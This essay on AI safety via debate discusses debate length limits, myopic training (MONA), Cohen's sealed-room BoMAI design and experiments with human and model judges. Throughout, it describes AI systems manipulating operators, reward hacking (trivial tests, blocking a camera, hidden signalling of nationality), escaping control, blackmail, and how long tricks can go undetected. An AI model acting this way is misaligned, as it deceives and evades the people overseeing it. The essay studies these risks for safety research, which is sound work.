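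The size of each increase matters too. If a topic becomes useful at 300 words and dangerous at 450, developers who double the length each time will go from 256, which is too short, to 512, which is too long. Raising the length by less than half each time would give them a length between 300 and 450, but they don't know those thresholds in advance. They would also have to start again with each more capable model, since it may need fewer words to do harm.

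The best reason to expect a gap is that short debates can achieve a surprising amount. Irving and colleagues note that if a person can compare any two vacation destinations correctly, two statements are enough to find the best one, because Bob wins if he can name a better place than Alice's. Questions about averages take longer. Checking the mean of a million numbers by repeated halving, as in the count of primes, would take about 20 rounds. At 50 words per round, that is 1,000 words, the length at which Cohen stops feeling safe.

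When a question needs a longer debate than the rules allow, the debaters should be able to say so. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters have 100 statements to settle who wins a board game with perfect play. If the losing player can hold out for longer than that, Alice, one of the debaters, can answer that the game is too long to settle and prove it by surviving 100 moves. If the operator rewards well-defended admissions of ignorance, a tight limit then leaves the question unanswered rather than producing a wrong answer.

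Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the operator's opinion after different statements. If the opinion is still swinging with each new statement when the debate ends, the debate is too short to be useful. This test would give the tiptoe approach a measurable stopping point. But a settled opinion is not evidence of safety, because manipulation can also produce one.

### Short statements and early warnings

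Irving and colleagues propose limiting the length of each statement. Under this limit, a debater can still plan across the whole debate, but its opponent can reply more often as it carries out the plan. In a 1,000-word debate, statements of 20 words give the debaters 50 turns, while statements of 500 words give them two.

This limit assumes that one short sentence is too little to manipulate the operator. Nobody has tested this with a system much more persuasive than any person. The assumption seems less safe for a model judge, because the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to mislead its judge with inserted remarks, which can be short.

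Irving and colleagues also hope that a sudden advantage for the first speaker would reveal early manipulation. As a rough calculation, suppose the first speaker normally wins half the time and learns a trick that works in one debate in ten. Its win rate rises to 55%, and developers would need about 400 debates to distinguish that from luck (at two standard errors). By then the trick will have worked about 40 times. If it works only once in a hundred debates, they would need about 40,000 debates, and it will have worked about 400 times. Less reliable tricks therefore succeed more times before anyone notices them. The warning comes too late if even one of those successes gives the debater lasting control.

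In self-play, win rates can fail to show that the debaters have learned a manipulative trick. If the trick works equally well for the first and second speaker, and both copies learn it, each side still wins half the debates. Developers would have to look for the trick in the transcripts or in what the operators did afterwards.

### A rare case with a large payoff

One commenter on Cohen's post disputed that a horizon of 1 is safe. Suppose the researchers unplug the keyboard, take the only key that allows anyone to enter the next character, and leave for a month's holiday. A system that optimizes only for the next input then has a month to gain control of it, for instance by manipulating its own memory chips to send phone signals and build a more powerful system.

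The researchers need not actually be on holiday. If they have only gone to lunch, but the system gives a holiday a probability of 1 in 1,000, it maximizes

W = (999/1,000) U + (1/1,000) V

where U is its reward if they come back as usual and V its reward if they don't. The commenter asks whether W is safe to maximize even if U is. Say that an honest reply scores 0.9 in the usual case and nothing in the rare one, so that W is 0.8991. A second reply scores slightly less in the usual case, 0.8995, but also starts a plan that scores 1 if the researchers stay away. Its W is 0.8996, so the system prefers it. More generally, the plan is worth including whenever it costs less in the usual case than about a thousandth of what it gains in the rare one.

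Cohen replied that the system can't choose the plan, because it chooses only which word to print, not which subroutines to run. He agreed that the problem could arise for a different kind of agent, one that chose its own computations. The commenter was also thinking of a message that brainwashes the reader, and Cohen asked how one word could do that. The commenter had assumed that the system could print as much text as it liked, and accepted that a strict exchange of one word for one input is "probably safe, and totally useless".

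Cohen's reply succeeds because the debater's output is small, not because its horizon is short. A word from a dictionary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information, so spelling out even a one-kilobyte program would take almost 500 words, though a persuasive system could use fewer by getting a person to write the program. The reply doesn't cover a debater that runs code to check its calculations, because that debater has a much larger set of actions.

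The objection also shows that a horizon counted in inputs does not limit how long the debate lasts. Designers could end the debate in a draw if nobody types for ten minutes, which would remove most of the value of V. A losing debater would still gain by sending the operator away, but its gain would be the half win from a draw rather than a month without supervision.

Cohen agrees that a horizon of 1 is useless. A system that plans only one input ahead has no reason to begin a sentence whose point comes ten words later. In a debate, only the last word before the verdict would earn a reward, and no debater would have a reason to prepare an argument or avoid a claim its opponent could refute.

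### Training that ignores later rewards

Cohen describes an idealized system that has a horizon because its designer specified one. Developers who train a model can try to get a similar result through myopic training, which adjusts each action only according to the reward that immediately follows it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

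where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Myopic training sets γ to zero. Discounting with a larger γ is a weaker safeguard, because a sufficiently large reward far in the future can still matter.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans is a problem for useful work whose benefits come late, as they often do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this by having an overseer judge how useful each action will be for the rest of the task and adding that judgement to the immediate reward. The system still learns to make long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none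 of which is enough alone. Getting an operator to run a program now in order to control the verdict later fits that definition.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, it might test a counting program only on an empty list and then write code that always returns zero, as Lindner, one of the lead researchers, explains in the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough tests it had not seen.

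In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decision.

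The third setting comes closest to a test of the tiptoe approach. In a small grid world, a program is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. The program can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps the program looked ahead from 1 to 50. One step was enough for good behaviour with a perfect overseer, but with a less reliable one the program had to look further ahead to do the task at all. It began to cheat once it looked far enough ahead, when blocking the camera, to include the extra reward, and the number of steps this took hardly depended on the overseer. Lindner estimates the safe range with a noisy overseer at something like 5 to 15 steps.

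So some planning horizons can be long enough to be useful but too short to be dangerous, and this range narrows as oversight gets worse. The length at which a horizon became dangerous also depended on where the boxes started, much as Cohen expects it to depend on the debate topic. But the researchers could find this range because they already knew the hack and could let it happen thousands of times without harm.

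The overseer in that experiment was also artificial, since its approval came from a program already trained to behave well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. In the original data, the ordinarily trained neural network blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA version never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, the program never blocked the camera either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. A program that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

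### Applying a short horizon to debate

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They advise keeping each step well below the size at which the system could do unacceptable damage. In a debate, the step could be one statement or the whole debate.

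If the step is one statement, the operator has to score each statement as it comes, which removes much of what makes debate effective. In the vacation example, the operator leans toward Bob as soon as Bob says Bali. Bob would keep the reward for that answer even after Alice explained that the passport won't arrive in time. Debate discourages bad answers because a debater whose answer is later refuted loses the debate, so the reward for the opening statement has to depend on the verdict.

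The operator could instead try to anticipate the refutation, but people use debate because they can't do this reliably. Letting a copy of the model play out the rest of the debate would reintroduce the later rewards. In the loan task, the hidden signalling returned when Farquhar and colleagues based their approval on how a frozen model finished the task. Filan raises a related problem, that an overseer may correctly predict a good-looking result without seeing the bad means that produce it. An operator would make this mistake by approving a statement because "I can tell this will convince me."

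If the step is the whole debate, refutation still works. Training then gives the debater no incentive to arrange advantages in later debates. This matters because a debater that counts the results of 100 debates may let an opponent's hack pass. But the debater can still gain by manipulating the operator before the verdict, so the developers must again ask how long a debate can safely be.

The forum post *AI safety via market making* argues that debate basically requires this kind of limit and that it is hard to enforce. If a system plans over many steps, it is hard to tell whether it plans only to the end of the episode. It would be easier to check that it doesn't plan over several steps at all. The post proposes an alternative to debate that allows this check, in which one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude and another writes whatever argument would change that prediction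 most. A commenter pointed out that if each argument may only make a claim about the sum of two numbers, debate can check the sum of a million numbers in about 20 steps, whereas the alternative needs on the order of a million.

Another forum post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, describes a simple test. Pressing a button gives a system 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next, so a system that counts only the present episode should press it. The post explains that such a system might still leave the button alone if it reasons that its counterparts in other episodes will choose as it does, since it would then give up 1 point and avoid losing 10. Copies that cooperate with each other in a debate could reason this way across debates too.

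Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals either. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training a model for long-term aims makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, even if the episodes are short. MONA's approval rewards behaviour that serves long-term aims, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and don't recommend it for current systems.

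### The tasks on which developers now train agents

Training has been moving toward longer horizons. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in early 2026 about the tasks that AI companies buy or build for reinforcement learning. They found growing interest in tasks with many steps across several programs, such as office work that ends with submitting a form. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

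*Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents over more than 75 exchanges with their tools, in a record of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It starts with short tasks and gradually lengthens them, as Cohen suggested, but it does so to avoid wasting computing power on early attempts at long tasks. The method doesn't include a search for a length at which to stop. Cohen's system prints one word per input, so a thousand inputs on his scale also means a thousand words, whereas *Long-MDR* uses far fewer inputs than that and far more text. A developer who uses Cohen's scale today therefore has to limit both the number of inputs and the amount of text.

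The rewards also tend to come at the end of the task. In the training set-up of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the agent's last token in the whole task receives a reward, and training has to assign credit among the earlier choices. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes supervision from the final outcome alone as typical for agents on long tasks where rewards are rare. This is the opposite of myopic training, although a debate that rewards the debaters only at the verdict has the same structure on a smaller scale.

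Longer tests don't always mean longer planning. METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks in its evaluation suite that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but these tasks measure what models can do, not how far ahead training rewarded them for planning. Garg (2026), in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, similarly asks whether a "sixteen-hour task horizon" refers to how long an agent runs, how much work it completes or how hard that work is. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides more direct evidence, citing several sources that report exploits taking more steps and becoming more complex.

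A developer building debaters today would probably start from a model that has already had some training on much longer tasks. Keeping the debates to a few hundred words would limit what debate training rewards, but the model could still use planning skills it had learned on those longer tasks.

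## Sealing the operator in a room with the debaters

As an alternative to limiting the horizon, Cohen proposes in *The “AI Debate” Debate* that the operator be put in a sealed room and the debate end as soon as the operator leaves. The operator could still go out and run a program that a debater had recommended, but it would run too late to help the debater win.

The older idea of an "AI box" cuts a computer off from everything except a screen. Cohen calls this "a box with a giant hole in it", because the person reading the screen can go and do whatever the system suggests. His box also contains the reader. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed it for a single system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) introduced BoMAI, and the 2021 article by Cohen and colleagues extended it.

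### How the door rule works

BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with one operator. It prints text on a screen, the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode by entering a reward of zero for every remaining step before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator comes in and starts the next episode.

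Cohen and colleagues draw a diagram of what can affect what. During an episode, each message from the system affects the state of the room, which includes the operator, and the state of the room determines the operator's replies and rewards. No arrow joins the room to the outside world until the episode is over. Then the operator can leave, act on what the system wrote, and come back. A message in episode 5 can therefore change the outside world and, through it, the rewards of episode 6, but it can affect the rewards of episode 5 only through the room.

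BoMAI chooses its messages only to raise the reward of the current episode, so gaining power over the outside world would not help it get reward. Cohen and colleagues call such a system unambitious. It may still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, especially over the operator.

All of this depends on the system ignoring later episodes, which training on short episodes does not guarantee. It also depends on how the system reasons about itself. A commenter on Cohen's (2019) forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether the system in episode 117 might trade rewards with itself in episodes 116 and 118. Cohen answered that BoMAI considers only what its own actions cause. Developers can't simply write that property into a language model, and some language models already cooperate with players they take to be copies of themselves.

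### The room

Cohen and colleagues call their design elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, lets air into the vacuum layers and unlocks the doors. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises at any other time, the system wipes the computer's memory and sets off explosives that destroy the whole structure with the operator in it, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining.

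Vibration is the hardest leak to stop, because something solid has to hold the glass box up. The proposed support damps vibrations and then adds enough random noise to mask the rest. Cohen and colleagues also consider an operator who moves around to signal to neutrino detectors outside, but a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years. They assume that information can travel only through vibrations, moving matter, light and gravitational waves, and that nobody can start a nuclear reaction with only their body and clothes.

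One commenter on the 2019 post would not trust any such room to contain a superintelligent system, which might understand physics better than the room's builders. The commenter also argued that the room needn't be secure if the system doesn't want to get out, and that the system needn't be safe if it can't get out. Cohen replied that he could only assign a high probability to the physical assumptions. He also held that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the room is secure. That answers the commenter's first conditional, because the system has no reason to get out only as long as getting out can't bring it any reward.

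A leak gives a debater an incentive to manipulate the operator only if its effects can get back into the room before the verdict. In an hour-long debate, the operator would have to signal to somebody outside, that person would have to start a program, and the program would have to reach the room's computer, all within the hour. An ordinary locked room without a telephone or a network connection would already make that very hard. The vacuum and the lasers guard against a system that could exploit almost any channel.

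### Why the diagram is not enough

The diagram shows what can affect the rewards that the operator gives, but the system, like a debater, could still believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory later holds. It would then have a reason to get the memory changed after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram does not guarantee reassuring behaviour, because the system acts on its own beliefs about causes and effects.

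Their solution is to make such beliefs improbable from the start. BoMAI considers a vast list of programs, or world-models, each of which predicts the operator's replies and rewards from the system's messages. It gives each world-model an initial probability, called a prior, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans with the most probable one. Each world-model alternates between two phases. During an episode it makes predictions but has only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't make predictions. The prior contains the factor

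β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so every additional cell makes a world-model less probable.

During an episode, the intended world-model only has to track the room. It can treat the outside world as frozen and later compute what happened there. A world-model in which the reward depends on later tampering can't predict the reward without first predicting what the operator will do after leaving. It therefore has to track the outside world during the episode, when memory is scarce.

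Suppose this takes ten extra cells. If β is a half, the penalty makes the tampering model 1,024 times less probable than the intended one, and if β is a tenth, ten billion times less probable. Further experience doesn't change this ratio as long as both models make the same predictions. But the penalty also applies to any detailed model of the room, so a system with a very small β needs more evidence before it starts to use accurate models.

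### What the theorem guarantees

A world-model is "benign" if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions bring about. The eventual-benignity theorem can be written as

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, every world-model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

For any risk the designers will tolerate, say 1%, β can be set small enough that BoMAI will, with at least 99% probability, eventually stop planning with ambitious world-models for good. The proof has three steps. First, the world-model in use becomes accurate with experience. Second, a strict enough penalty will probably rule out, in the long run, any world-model that needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Third, if every accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, only benign ones remain.

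Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over for whole episodes when the system expects to learn a lot from watching, and these takeovers become less and less frequent.

These results assume that the true world-model is on BoMAI's list, which is why the list has to be so vast, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The most questionable assumption is that ambitious world-models need more memory. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and took the smallest neural network among the better-performing entries for each. The width of its largest layer ranged from 8 units, for a pendulum described by three numbers, to 1,600, for a walking robot described by 24. However, an easier version of the walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed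 only 400. The width therefore reflects a task's difficulty as well as its size, and the evidence doesn't include a comparison between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world around it.

In 2019 David Krueger and another commenter raised a more specific doubt. To predict the rewards, a world-model has to predict the operator, who is thinking about what will happen after the episode. The world-model could reuse those thoughts to predict the outside world with little extra computation. Their objection concerned an earlier version of BoMAI that penalized computing time, but it applies to memory too. Cohen replied that the operator won't have imagined everything that matters, so predicting real events will still take some extra computation. That is plausible, though the smaller the extra amount, the stricter the penalty has to be.

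The theorem gives no estimate of when BoMAI becomes unambitious. Another commenter pointed out that this kind of guarantee is easier to get than it seems. If BoMAI tampered with its memory and gained nothing, it would assign less probability to the world-model that led to the attempt, so it would make only finitely many attempts even without the memory penalty. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He and his colleagues offer only an informal argument for the early period. They expect the system to learn quickly that it earns nothing once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. A language model learns these things in the opposite order, since it has read a lot about the outside world before its first debate.

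Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with countless alternatives. Its designers call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the exhaustive search for the best move in a game, which came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. A developer training debaters today could copy the door rule and reward each debate separately, but would have no equivalent of BoMAI's prior, so the proof would not apply.

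### Two debaters in one room

BoMAI on its own has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a team could test an answer outside the room, learn from its failure, return with a new proposal, and ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail too. Wei Dai pointed out in 2019 that the team would then be searching the tree of arguments and counterarguments by hand, a search that debate is meant to automate.

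When Wei Dai asked whether debate was already benign in BoMAI's sense, Cohen said no and gave an early version of his 2020 objection. Wei Dai then suggested shutting the judge and both debaters in the room. Cohen thought this might be enough, but didn't know how to show it without the rest of BoMAI. The 2021 article describes the two-debater version in one paragraph, without proving anything about it.

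Under the rules, both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let p be a debater's chance of winning if the debate continues. Opening the door lowers that debater's expected payoff from p to 0. This is a drop of 0.5 in an even debate and 0.05 for a debater with a 5% chance of winning. A debater that is sure to lose gets 0 either way, so it is indifferent to the door opening.

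Without the room, a debater with a 5% chance of winning would gain from any trick that had an 8% chance of giving it control of the verdict. With the room, if the trick requires the operator to go out and run something, the debater is certain to lose if it works. A debater with no chance of winning is still a weak point, because even a slight preference for some other outcome could lead it to try to get the door opened. Designers could deduct a little from both debaters' scores, say 0.1, whenever the door opens early, so that even this debater would do better to keep it shut.

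But the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, because the debaters' rewards total 1 if the debate is completed and 0 if the operator opens the door early. Both debaters therefore have an incentive to keep the door shut, as the designers intend, but this can also discourage one from exposing the other's manipulation. The same problem arises when both debaters lose for confusing the judge. Suppose Bob notices Alice manipulating the operator, and a warning would raise his chance of winning from 50% to 60% if the operator stays. Bob does better by keeping quiet if the warning has more than a one in six chance of making the operator walk out. Designers can largely avoid this by telling operators to enter a verdict before they touch the door, so that an alarmed operator would penalize only Alice.

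The debaters also have unequal amounts to lose if the room opens early. When Alice has a 95% chance of winning and Bob has a 5% chance, she loses nineteen times as much as he does. If Alice expects Bob to drive the operator out of the room when she presses him too hard, she may do better by easing off.

Suppose the game stays zero-sum, so that an early opening gives Alice v and Bob 1 − v, and let p be Alice's chance of winning. Alice gains by opening the door if v is greater than p, and Bob gains if v is less than p, so v must equal p exactly to give neither a reason to open it. Declaring a draw, for instance, gives whichever debater is behind a reason to get the operator to leave. The computer would have to know each debater's chances at every moment, and any error would give one of them a reason to open the door. Making both debaters lose is cruder but needs no estimate, and seems the better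 choice.

The door rule also distorts some answers. In another example from Wei Dai, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because a yes would make the operator leave and the remaining rewards would be zero. In a debate, both sides would have the same motive to play down the emergency. Giving a single reward that ends the episode removes most of the problem, as Cohen accepted. A debate's verdict already works that way, though the operator would still have to wait for the debate to end before seeking treatment.

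Cohen and colleagues describe a second way to get correct answers. The system writes a message, the operator predicts an event, and the system scores well if the prediction is accurate. This version also needs the room, because otherwise the system would gain by replacing the operator with something better at predicting.

### What the operator carries out

The room removes the debaters' reward for affecting the outside world, but the debate can still affect it. An operator who believes a wrong answer may act on it after leaving. Cohen regards such errors as correctable, but a wrong answer about how to contain a dangerous system might leave nobody the chance to correct it.

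Wei Dai was more worried about an operator who leaves with new convictions. The system might persuade the operator of a worldview that implies giving it the maximum reward, and the operator might then spread that worldview. Wei Dai put the probability above 90% that something like this would be the system's best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen thought that a side effect nobody was aiming for was unlikely to be catastrophic. He suggested dividing the room so that a second operator could watch the first for signs of hypnosis and end the episode if any appeared.

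Wei Dai objected that fixing one kind of manipulation after another means encountering more kinds. If one kind in a hundred is catastrophic, a single trial carries a 1% risk, but fifty trials, each with a different kind, carry a combined risk of about 39%. Cohen wasn't persuaded, and neither had evidence on how common the catastrophic kinds are. Two debaters should be safer than one system here, since each debater loses if the operator becomes devoted to the other. How much safer depends on how often a debater can block the other's attempt.

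The system could also blackmail the operator by threatening damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. Because it doesn't care about that world, it would have no reason to call the damage off afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that the system can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. They add that threatening a worldwide catastrophe is probably not the system's most credible option. The first reply works against an open threat, but they also acknowledge that the operator might unknowingly serve as the system's agent. To prevent that, the operator would have to ignore everything the system wrote, including the answer to their question.

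Another objection is that the operator's weakness may be a safeguard. One commenter argued that a system that can easily fool the operator into giving full reward will never try anything harder, so a more resistant operator makes other kinds of escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, since other kinds of escape earn no reward in a secure room. If the commenter is right, adding an opponent makes those escapes more attractive to both debaters, because it makes the operator harder to fool.

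### Thousands of verdicts

Using the sealed room for only one debate would achieve little. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, whose team at OpenAI had tested debate with people, said that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the answer. The benefit comes from training over many debates, so developers would have to use the room for every debate that a human judges during training.

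Suppose training needs 10,000 human verdicts and each takes two hours, including the time to lock the room, pump out the air and let it back in. That is 20,000 hours, or a year with ten rooms in use 40 hours a week. A large company could afford this, but it would be far slower than paying people to judge debates at their desks.

Even if a model judged the remaining debates, the engineers who read the transcripts would be outside the room. Developers could apply Cohen's principle to these engineers by finalizing a debate's rewards, and using those rewards for training, before anyone reads the transcript. A debater would then gain nothing in that debate by manipulating an engineer. This precaution would not stop a debater that can reach the scoring code directly, and it delays people's first chance to notice a new trick.

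The room is also a safeguard only during training. Once the system is in use, people will read its answers at their own computers and act on them at once. The developers would be relying on the system to behave outside the room as it had learned to behave inside.

### Safety without competitiveness

Christiano doubted that the method would be worth much even if it worked. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he pointed out that the method provides answers that look good to a human but may not be good. Anyone relying on it while others used less restricted AI advisers would soon fall behind.

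He developed this in reply to *The “AI Debate” Debate*. He argued that safety without competitiveness matters mostly when one project has a very large lead or when AI abilities rise very suddenly, since otherwise other people's systems would already be just as dangerous. He also thought research at this stage should find out which approaches could work at all, so usefulness matters as much as safety, and Cohen granted that point.

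On the rest, Cohen objected that the argument would count against any plan for using dangerous abilities safely, since somebody else would always have used them unsafely first. He also expected that, during the months when the leading projects were ahead, nobody else would have anything more valuable than a worker hired online for small tasks. Christiano replied that many people would have far more valuable systems well before then. Cohen withdrew the word "valuable", saying he had meant better at killing without being caught, and became less confident in his position. He proposed separate research plans for a world where somebody has a long lead and one where nobody does.

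Christiano also held that people who can't protect themselves from an AI system in their own laboratory, under conditions they control, probably couldn't protect themselves from the systems outside it. Cohen disagreed, with a narrower case in mind, in which a team is safe from its own system only because it controls the conditions carefully, and is far enough ahead that no comparable system exists elsewhere yet. The sealed room is useful in exactly that case, for as long as the lead lasts. With a six-month lead, the ten rooms in the example would produce about 5,000 verdicts. The resulting debaters would then have to be good enough to help protect against the systems that rivals were about to build.

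A team might also stop using the sealed room early. Another commenter predicted that owners would have strong incentives to switch off the safety measures and use the system continuously in the real world. Cohen thought they wouldn't do this if they believed it would wipe out humanity. A rival team that considers the danger small doesn't have that reason to keep its operators in the room.

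## Testing a debate before relying on it

Developers can plan a debate's rules, length and room, but they need experiments to find out how well people will judge it. Nearly all published experiments measure whether the judge picks the right answer, so they provide much less evidence about whether a debater could get the operator to act on its behalf.

### The usual experiment

To test a debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They can hide information from the judge, such as a story that only the debaters have read, or choose a judge less skilled than the debaters. Two debaters then defend different answers, the judge picks one, and the researchers count how often the judge is right.

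That count needs a baseline, since the judge might have done as well without help. The most common baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers usually assign the adviser an answer to defend, and choose a wrong one half the time.

The choice of adviser to compare debate against has a large effect on the result. The usual adviser is assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything it says will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser could choose its own answer and chose correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Debate therefore looks better when compared with the usual adviser than it would when compared with an honest one that chose its own answer.

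*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate with the usual kind of adviser than with a debate. When people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In one study reviewed in *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result. Comparing a debate with such an adviser is artificial, but it suits the question of operator safety because the lone chatbot that Cohen describes would also have a reason to mislead.

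### Hidden passages and visible problems

Many early trials used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount how the results changed with the set-up. Short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the passage. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the passage from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

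A debater who has read a hidden passage can help the judge just by quoting from it. The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. An earlier study led by Kenton, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), used weak models to judge strong ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate had a smaller lead over consultancy there, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no information was hidden.

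Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but they didn't force any model to lie. One model proposed its own solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. They scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of their five pairs of strong and weak models. In the other two, the changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points were indistinguishable from no effect. Most of the benefit came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. The critics helped only where they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so a developer could check for that advantage before relying on debate.

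Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in these trials, so debates may not need them to work well when the debaters are not manipulative. The trials are weak evidence about whether extra rounds protect the operator from manipulation. If a debater starts to manipulate the operator in its second speech, only a later speech can expose it, and no debater in the trials was trying to do this.

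### People who already have opinions

A human operator may have views on the question before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two AI systems and fell by 1.3% after a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Language models given the personas of such people were more accurate after debate than the people themselves (78.5% compared with 70.1%).

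Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, including mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, in experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy spoke three times, for at most 100 words. By design, about half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

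Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished about nine points higher. Still, people had only two statements to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time, and over 40% chose the false statement even after reading the debate.

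Carro and colleagues also checked whether people applied the correction to a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. Groups of judges did better than single judges, going from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting.

Models were less consistent as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. Both already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could correct few answers and could easily turn right ones wrong. When similar models discussed a case as a panel, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A developer who replaces human judges with several copies of one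 model may therefore make false arguments more persuasive.

### Whether an opponent cancels persuasion

These trials suggest that the effect of persuasive skill on judges' accuracy depends on whether the persuader has an opponent. A more persuasive lone adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time, made judges less accurate. Greater persuasiveness improved judges' accuracy when two models argued against each other over a hidden passage, because the debater defending the truth also became more persuasive.

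But rhetorical tricks can work even when an opponent argues the other side. The four kinds that Liu and colleagues inserted into debates about detective stories shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, though the experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any one kind separately. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

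Speaking order mattered more than the tricks. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The manipulative side also did better when it spoke first, winning 67% of the time compared with 50%. Earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time. Designers evidently can't assume that either position always helps. The simplest precaution is to swap the order and see whether the verdict changes.

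Honest debaters may have a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured what models believed about subjective questions, then had them debate before a judge whose assigned persona was likely to disagree. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. The questions had no right answers, so the finding does not show that true answers win debates. A model trained to win from either side might also become just as persuasive when it argues against its beliefs.

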